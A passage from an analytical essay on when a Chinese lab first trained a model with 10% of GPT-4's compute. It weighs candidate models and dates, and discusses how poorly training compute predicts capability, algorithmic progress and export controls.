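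A better compromise is to accept any estimate above the threshold when the developer has published the inputs, and to require the estimate to exceed it by a set margin when the inputs are guesses. On Manifold, a market's creator can instead resolve to a percentage, so a question with a Speculative estimate of 3.0e24 FLOP could resolve at 57%. This would score forecasters on what the evidence supports, but they would need to agree on the error model beforehand.

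### Checking the date of the 10% crossing

Metaculus recorded 28 May 2024 as the date a Chinese lab trained a model with at least 2.1e24 FLOP. The table lists the main candidates released around or before that date. The last column gives the earliest date that can be established for each estimate or for the published details it is based on.

| Model and developer | Release | Estimated FLOP | When the estimate or its inputs appeared |
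|---|---|---|---|
| SenseChat, SenseTime | April 2023 | 3.9e24 (Speculative) | In Epoch's data by 2025 |
| GLM-4 (0116), Zhipu AI | January 2024 | 1.2e25 | Token count in June 2024; on Epoch's list by mid-2025 |
| DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek | May 2024 | 1.0e24 | Inputs in May 2024 |
| Doubao-pro, ByteDance | May 2024 (first version) | 2.5e25 | On Epoch's list by mid-2025 |
| Qwen2-72B, Alibaba | June 2024 | 3.0e24 | Inputs in July 2024 |

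We could not establish which model led Metaculus to choose 28 May. No model in the table came out that day. Qwen2-72B, the clearest case of a Chinese model above the threshold, came out about ten days later. DeepSeek-V2 came out three weeks before 28 May, but its compute was half the threshold.

The date may therefore be when Metaculus's administrators decided the question rather than when a model was released. The question by dschwarz and will_aldred on whether China would have a frontier lab resolved the same day, so one review of the evidence could easily have settled both. That review may have relied on a model missing from the table, or on an early estimate that Epoch has since changed.

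DeepSeek-V2 may still have triggered the resolution, even though its training compute was below the threshold. It was the newest prominent Chinese model with published details, and its compute was easy to overestimate in two ways. Using its total parameters instead of its active ones gives 1.1e25 FLOP, and imputing compute from its test scores gives 4.6e24 FLOP, both above the threshold. There is no direct evidence that anyone at Metaculus made either mistake.

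GLM-4 is the strongest reason to doubt the recorded date. The "0116" in its name refers to 16 January 2024, which is 133 days before 28 May. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 1.2e25 FLOP, almost six times the threshold, and grades the estimate "High-precision" even though the parameter count behind it is a guess.

The guess could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. With ten trillion training tokens, GLM-4 would have reached the threshold with only 35 billion active parameters. If it had 130 billion, like Tsinghua University's earlier GLM-130B, 2.7 trillion tokens would have been enough. The main doubt is whether the January version was trained on all the data that Zhipu described in June, but it probably still reached the threshold.

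Metaculus had resolved a related question much sooner. *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) opened on 11 January, five days before GLM-4's release, and resolved Yes on 15 February. The timing is consistent with GLM-4 having led to that resolution, but "frontier" can refer to test scores as well as compute. If the question required about a tenth of GPT-4's compute, it would be hard to explain why the 10% question stayed open for another 103 days.

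In April 2024, no one could have resolved the question just by looking up GLM-4's compute. Rahman and colleagues' dataset that month listed 19 Chinese models with confirmed compute above 1e23 FLOP, but GLM-4 would have been among the unconfirmed models because it had no published token count. A careful administrator working in May could therefore still have missed it.

Metaculus backdates "when" questions to the day their criteria were met, so the answer should be 16 January 2024 or earlier if the release date counts and Epoch's current figure is right. But if the criteria required a published estimate at the time of the crossing, 28 May could be the correct answer, even though a Chinese lab had crossed the threshold months before.

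If the date moved to January, the community's median forecast of 3 July 2024 would be 169 days late instead of 36, and the answer would fall more than six weeks before the middle half of the forecast began. If Qwen2-72B were the first model to cross the threshold, the median would be about 26 days late. The choice of which model counts as first therefore affects how accurate the forecast looks more than most improvements in forecasting method could.

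RAND's procedure would give yet another result. SenseChat came out before the 10% question opened, so RAND's rule on earlier models would void the question if it were applied strictly and Hong Kong's SenseTime counted as Chinese. That outcome would depend on a single estimate rated Speculative, and the log-normal calculation gives only a 62% chance that SenseChat actually crossed the threshold.

GLM-4, like SenseChat, is evidence that a model crossed the threshold before 28 May. Even if the error in GLM-4's compute estimate were as large as that of a Speculative estimate, there would be an 80% chance that the model was above the threshold. If the errors in the two models' estimates are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them crossed it. The recorded date is therefore probably too late, although the exact crossing date is still uncertain.

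An earlier candidate could still turn up, especially from China. Epoch AI says its coverage may be worse for Chinese models, which are harder to find through Chinese-language documents and websites, though its staff think the problem is limited at the frontier. When Rahman and colleagues searched Baidu, a Chinese search engine, for phrases such as "trillion parameter", they found many large models they hadn't known about.

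A future question could handle such discoveries by setting a date after which new evidence no longer changes the answer. A cut-off six months after the first credible report of a crossing would have worked reasonably well here. If the administrators had provisionally accepted 28 May, they could have revised the answer until late November 2024. Zhipu's token count appeared in June, so they could have used it to move the answer to January. The SenseChat figure would have mattered only if it had appeared by the cut-off.

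## What crossing a threshold shows about a model's capability

A Chinese lab had almost certainly trained a model with more than 2.1e24 FLOP by mid-2024, whichever exact date is right. Many readers of the question probably also wanted to know how good that model was. Chinese models were already close to GPT-4's test scores by then, and one of them had used only half the threshold's compute, although the "10% of GPT-4" in the question's title makes the crossing sound like an early step towards GPT-4.

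### Why more compute usually means a better model

Individual tests become too easy within a year or two, so comparing models over longer periods requires a measure that combines many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha(C - D))$

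Here *C* is the model's capability (not its compute, as in earlier formulas), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function *σ* is the S-shaped curve used in benchmark imputation, here running from 0 to 100%. The fit finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This puts models on one scale even if they have no benchmarks in common. The fit doesn't use training compute, so any relationship between compute and the index is an empirical finding.

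Capability clearly rises with training compute, and this is easiest to see among models that one developer trained in the same way. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest Llama 3.1 model and took about 50 times the compute to train. On Epoch AI's version of the index, where GPT-5 scores 150, the small model scores 115.5 and the large one 127.7, a gain of about 7 points for each tenfold increase in compute. In the older and weaker Llama 2 family, the score rose 19 points for each tenfold increase.

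Comparisons across all models are less reliable, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Epoch AI notes that general capability correlates strongly with both release date and training compute.

GPT-4 scores 125.8. If a tenfold cut in compute lowers the score by 7 points, a model made with GPT-4's methods and a tenth of its compute would score about 119. GPT-3.5, which used an estimated 12% of GPT-4's compute, scores 118.6. The close match is partly luck, since both scores are uncertain, but it shows that a lab as efficient as OpenAI that crossed the 10% line in early 2023 would have had a model about as good as GPT-3.5.

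A large run is also evidence about the developer. Someone had to pay for the chips, connect them and keep them working together for weeks. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the think tank CNAS, called massive amounts of compute "the cost of entry" for training frontier models.

### Models near the 10% line

The table compares GPT-4 with several models near the threshold. The last column gives each model's time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a set success rate.

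| Model | Release | Training FLOP | ECI | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 125.8 | 5.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 2.6e24 | 118.6 | – |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 3.8e24 | 111.3 | – |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0e24 | 125.5 | – |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0e24 | 125.3 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (updated version) | March 2025 | 3.4e24 | 136.5 | 23 |
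| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9e24 | 139.6 | 42 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2e24 | 145.1 | 54 |

Six of these models used between 2.6e24 and 4.9e24 FLOP, less than a twofold difference. Their ECI scores differ by 34 points, which is more than the gap between GPT-4 and the highest-scoring model of December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A forecaster can therefore infer very little about how good a model is from the fact that it is just above the 10% threshold.

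Crossing the compute threshold was neither sufficient nor necessary to match GPT-4's score. Falcon 180B comfortably exceeded the threshold but scored below GPT-3.5 and no better than Llama 2-70B, which used less than a quarter as much compute. DeepSeek-V2 didn't reach the threshold but scored almost the same as GPT-4.

The older models' scores are imprecise. Epoch's interval for GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7, so the index can't show whether DeepSeek-V2 or Qwen2-72B was as capable as GPT-4. The time horizons suggest that Qwen2-72B was weaker at longer tasks, although those intervals overlap too.

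### DeepSeek-V3 against GPT-4

DeepSeek-V3 is a stronger case because its lead over GPT-4 is large. Its pre-training used about 3.3e24 FLOP, or 16% of GPT-4's estimated compute. (Epoch's figure of 3.4e24 FLOP includes later training stages.) DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares the model directly with the original GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended prompts. A later version of GPT-4 judged pairs of answers, and DeepSeek-V3 had a win rate of 85.5% against the March 2023 model. On MMLU it scored 88.5%, compared with the 86.4% OpenAI published for GPT-4, though the two companies didn't use identical test conditions.

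DeepSeek ran most of its other comparisons against GPT-4o, OpenAI's newer model from May 2024. DeepSeek-V3 scored 59.1% to GPT-4o's 49.9% on GPQA, and 90.2% to 74.6% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. It scored lower on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts, with 24.9% to GPT-4o's 38.2%. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* attributes the lower score mainly to design choices, including more training on Chinese knowledge.

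Some of DeepSeek-V3's skill came from compute that is not counted in its training total. During post-training, DeepSeek trained the model on answers from one of its R1 reasoning models, a form of distillation. When DeepSeek tried the technique on an earlier model, V2.5, the MATH-500 score rose from 74.6% to 83.2%. Post-training took only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours, but that total excludes the compute used to train the reasoning model.

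Even with that caveat, DeepSeek-V3 is strong evidence that a lab could beat the original GPT-4 with far less compute 21 months later. It can't show how much of the reduction came from DeepSeek's own ideas and how much from methods that had spread through the field.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Researchers call this kind of saving algorithmic progress, although the term also covers savings from better data. They usually measure it as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability.

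Ho and colleagues estimate it with the equation

$C = k \ln F + b$

where *F* is training compute in FLOP and *b* measures the quality of a developer's methods. They took *k* from three families of Llama models, because models in one family share the same methods and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year. The answer depends heavily on the choice of family. Llama 2 gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

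Other estimates are just as scattered:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6x | Data and model size held fixed |
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3x | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x (1x to 50x) | Leading models, excluding distilled ones |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10x (2x to 50x) | All training, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16x to 60x | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 |

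The lowest figure comes from Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, and the highest from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI followed the most efficient model at each capability level. The median over those levels is 16x, and an average with subjective weights is 60x. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives 10x as a best guess and describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy".

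Models that match GPT-4 with less compute provide a simple check on the rate of algorithmic progress. DeepSeek-V2 came within half a point of GPT-4's ECI score 14 months later with a twenty-first of the compute, which implies that the compute needed to reach that score fell by about 14x a year. Qwen2-72B, released one month after DeepSeek-V2, also came within half a point, but with a seventh of GPT-4's compute, which implies a fall of only 5x a year. Two similar models from the same spring can therefore give rates almost a factor of three apart, so a single figure for algorithmic progress is unreliable.

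What a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute could do when the question resolved depends on how fast the compute needed to match a given model was falling. On 28 May 2024, nearly 15 months after GPT-4's release, matching GPT-4 would have taken about 5.6e24 FLOP if that requirement fell 3x a year, 2.4e24 at 6x and 1.3e24 at 10x. At 6x, the requirement had fallen nearly to the threshold, but this was a coincidence of timing and lasted only a few months. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on restraining advanced AI, points out that regulators who rely on compute thresholds would have to keep lowering them as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

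Compute still matters, because some of the new methods work better at larger scales. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual innovations from 2012 to 2023. At small scales, they could account for an efficiency gain of less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold total that an earlier study had estimated for the period. Much of the rest seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with compute. According to Epoch AI, the advantage of a modern transformer over the older LSTM design in these experiments was 6.3x for a run of 1e15 FLOP and 26x for one of 3e16. The largest runs are over a billion times bigger than either, so applying the result to them is a large extrapolation. If it holds, a lab without much compute can't get the full benefit of the best methods even when it knows them.

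Compute also matters for a lab's position relative to its rivals. Epoch AI argues that more efficient methods close the gap between two labs only if they help the lab with less compute more. If both become five times as efficient, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold. Distillation is the most likely exception, since a weaker lab can train on the outputs of the leader's models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch guesses that distillation narrows the gap severalfold but doesn't close a tenfold gap.

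### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 used about 6.6e25 FLOP by Epoch's estimate, a quarter of the middle hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5. But GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the ECI and GPT-4.5 scores 137.2, so a forecaster who ranked the two by training compute would have wrongly expected GPT-4.5 to score higher.

Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI having found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new methods for reasoning models, tripling the small post-training budget became as useful as tripling the large pre-training budget. In Epoch's illustration, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on reasoning methods and match a model that had cost $200 million to pre-train. The tenfold saving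 is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks this would have taken too much time and experimental compute while Anthropic was ahead in coding. The comparison also somewhat overstates what GPT-5 gained from training alone, because its score includes the benefit of long reasoning before each answer, which a training-compute threshold does not count.

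Like GPT-5, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Progress on the ECI sped up over roughly the same period. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. Grok 4 used over seven times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored slightly lower, at 147.4.

Epoch replied that the saving would be temporary. By one estimate, developers could scale up reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at a hundredth of the pre-training budget would equal that budget after eight months, and further growth would require much larger runs. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

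That forecast looks right. The estimate of nearly 1e27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra is well above the top of the hardware-based range for GPT-4.5. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave GPT-6 Astra the highest ECI score, 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a higher compute estimate, 1.3e27 FLOP, for a leading 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. If so, growth resumed sooner than Josh You of Epoch expected, since he told Transformer in 2025 that a 1e27 FLOP pre-training run was unlikely before 2027.

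Compute is still an unreliable guide to capability, even with the return of larger training runs. GPT-6 Astra used about 15 times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored 16 points higher. At the Llama 3.1 rate of 7 points per tenfold increase, the extra compute accounts for only about half of that gain, although a rate from 2024 models may not apply to much larger ones. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that Anthropic says advanced the frontier.

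### What a crossing can still show

Crossing the 10% line is better evidence of a developer's resources than of its model's capability. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips in under two months. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A lab that completes a run like this has at least that much hardware and the skill to use it, and its total budget is probably much larger than the cost of the run.

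Crossing the threshold of 10% of GPT-4's compute was more informative in 2023 than it is now. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have enough capacity by the end of 2027 for over 225 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. The site could then complete the equivalent of one run a tenth that size about every 20 minutes.

The crossing also shows only that US export controls on advanced chips hadn't stopped training at this scale, not that they had no effect. Nvidia had designed the H800 to stay within the limits then in force. Epoch AI cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, most of them weakened versions. About 700 H100s could reach the 10% line in 90 days. If the weakened chips had only a fifth of the H100's speed, 3,500 would have been enough, or about 0.35% of that year's deliveries. To prevent a crossing, the controls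 would have had to keep almost all such chips out of China.

A crossing also doesn't show that China can do without foreign chips. Epoch AI's data includes 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, and developers trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. Epoch AI also found trade data consistent with $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia. Forecasters studying export controls would learn more from a threshold near the current frontier, and from asking which chips the developer used.

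CNAS predicted in March 2024 that developers cut off from better chips would match earlier frontier models after two to three years, because algorithmic progress would make up for older hardware. Chinese models matched GPT-4 on the ECI in about 14 to 18 months. This shows how little a compute gap of this size delayed them, but it isn't a fair test of the prediction because Chinese labs could still buy or rent fairly good chips.

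### Targets based on capability

A question writer who wants to know when China will match GPT-4 can ask about capability directly. The ECI could have settled such a question, although it didn't exist in 2023. In Epoch's data from December 2025, the first Chinese model to score higher than GPT-4 was Qwen2.5-72B, released on 19 September 2024. DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen2-72B, released earlier that year, fell less than half a point short.

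That date could shift as easily as the one for the compute threshold. OpenAI updated GPT-4 in June 2023, and the updated version scores only 121.9. If the question had used that version as the reference, DeepSeek-V2 would have resolved it in May 2024. Using time horizons gives a later date. Qwen2.5-72B reached 5.2 minutes, just short of GPT-4's 5.4, and the first Chinese model in the data to exceed GPT-4 was DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024. Three reasonable definitions of "as good as GPT-4" give dates that span more than seven months.

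The index also doesn't cover every model. A model needs results on at least four of its benchmarks to get a general score, and Epoch concentrates on testing frontier models. Epoch's December 2025 data has no score for SenseChat, GLM-4 or Doubao-pro, three of the main candidates for the first Chinese model to cross the 10% threshold, so the index can't show whether any of them was better than GPT-4.

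Scores can also change, because Epoch refits the index as new results arrive. In November 2026 it switched to a Bayesian model to estimate uncertainty better. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that an ECI value is useful only for comparing models. A forecasting question should therefore be whether a Chinese model scores higher than GPT-4 in the same edition of the index, since a revision could move GPT-4's score away from a fixed target of 126.

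A single score hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 combines 170 in mathematics with 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tend to do better on coding tests than their overall capability predicts, and worse on tests involving images. The choice of benchmarks can therefore determine which of two close models scores higher overall.

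Developers can also train specifically for the tests. A lab could raise its ECI score this way without making its model much more useful, but it can pass a compute threshold only by doing the computation. Even when a lab hasn't trained for the tests, its model's score may be a poor guide to how well the model does practical work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard it sets for employees.

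Time horizons measure something closer to practical work, but the estimates become very imprecise for strong models. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 289 minutes, with an interval from 109 to 1,225 minutes. A question asking when a model would reach four hours could resolve Yes on that estimate even if the true figure was under two hours.
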